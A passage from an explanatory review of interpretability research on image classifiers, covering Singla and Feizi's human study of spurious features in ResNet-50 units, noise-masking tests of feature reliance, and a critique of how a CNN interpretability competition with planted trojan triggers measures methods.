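- the same photographs with a heat map that marked where the unit was active
- five optimized images, each made by starting from one of these photographs and changing it to increase the unit's activation.

Five workers judged whether the unit in each pair focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer counted. They judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious, and these came from 93 classes. For three classes ("space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt"), all five units were spurious.

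Singla and Feizi then checked whether five photographs were enough to identify a feature. They collected the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class, and showed workers the top five and bottom five of these. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs (95%), most workers said that the heat maps marked the same thing in both groups, so the description holds somewhat beyond the top five images. The check didn't cover the other 95% of the class or test whether the original judgement was right.

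To find out whether other networks use these features, they disturbed one region at a time with random noise:

x′ = x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

Here x is the photograph, z is random noise and σ = 0.25 sets its strength. The mask m comes from the heat map and has values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel's noise by the mask's value there. The noise is therefore strongest where the unit is most active, and the picture stays recognizable.

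The clearest example is "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the images without added noise correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, at least one spurious feature caused a drop at least 20 points larger than at least one core feature did. Averaged over all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

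The workers' judgement alone does not predict how much a network depends on a feature. They judged unit 925 to be spurious for black swans, red-breasted mergansers and hippopotamuses. Adding noise to the image regions that activate the unit lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for the swans, 3.1 for the mergansers and 27.7 for the hippopotamuses. This test is imperfect because the soft masks used to place the noise can also cover part of the animal. *Spurious Features Everywhere* avoids that problem by adding photographs that contain the feature without the object.

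The study provides less evidence about what the optimized images contributed. Singla and Feizi give an example in which they clearly helped, where the heat map covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it and the optimized image strengthened the wires. But when workers explained their answers, they used "highlighted", which referred to the heat maps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", which referred to the optimized images, only 29 times. This is partly because the instructions were to use the optimized images only when the heat map was unclear. The study also had no group that worked without the optimized images. It shows that people can find real faults with the three kinds of image together, but they may have relied mostly on the photographs and heat maps.

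### From planted faults to real ones

*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes the benchmark as a basic "sanity check". Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. But the strength of an association is not all that matters. Styles were among the most reliable triggers, yet people almost never recognized them. Objects worked less than half the time and were the easiest to recognize with the best methods. How well a method does on real faults probably depends on what kind of trigger they have.

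Planted faults can also be easier to notice because their triggers look out of place. A fork stands out in an image made for "cicada" because it has nothing to do with cicadas, but a person could see water in an image made for "drake" and think it normal. Entrants in the competition also knew that a fault existed, which class it affected and that its trigger was an object. Someone examining an ordinary network knows none of this and has no clean copy to compare it with.

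The multiple-choice format probably raised the scores as well, since a person needs much less from an image to pick a fork from eight options than to think of a fork unprompted. With SNAFUE's images, people picked the right object from eight options 77% of the time, but Nguyen, using the same method, named only one of the four secret objects. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two tests used different faults and the second result rests on a few guesses by one entrant.

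The main claim for optimized images is that they separate a cause from whatever usually accompanies it. Neither the benchmark nor the competition tests this, because the emoji appeared on photographs of every kind and nothing else regularly appeared with it. A direct test would plant a fault whose trigger almost always appears beside some harmless object, then give one group of people photographs, another optimized images and a third both. O'Mahony and colleagues studied something close to such a fault, a network that recognized a square partly by its position, but their experiment had no participants and did not compare the methods.
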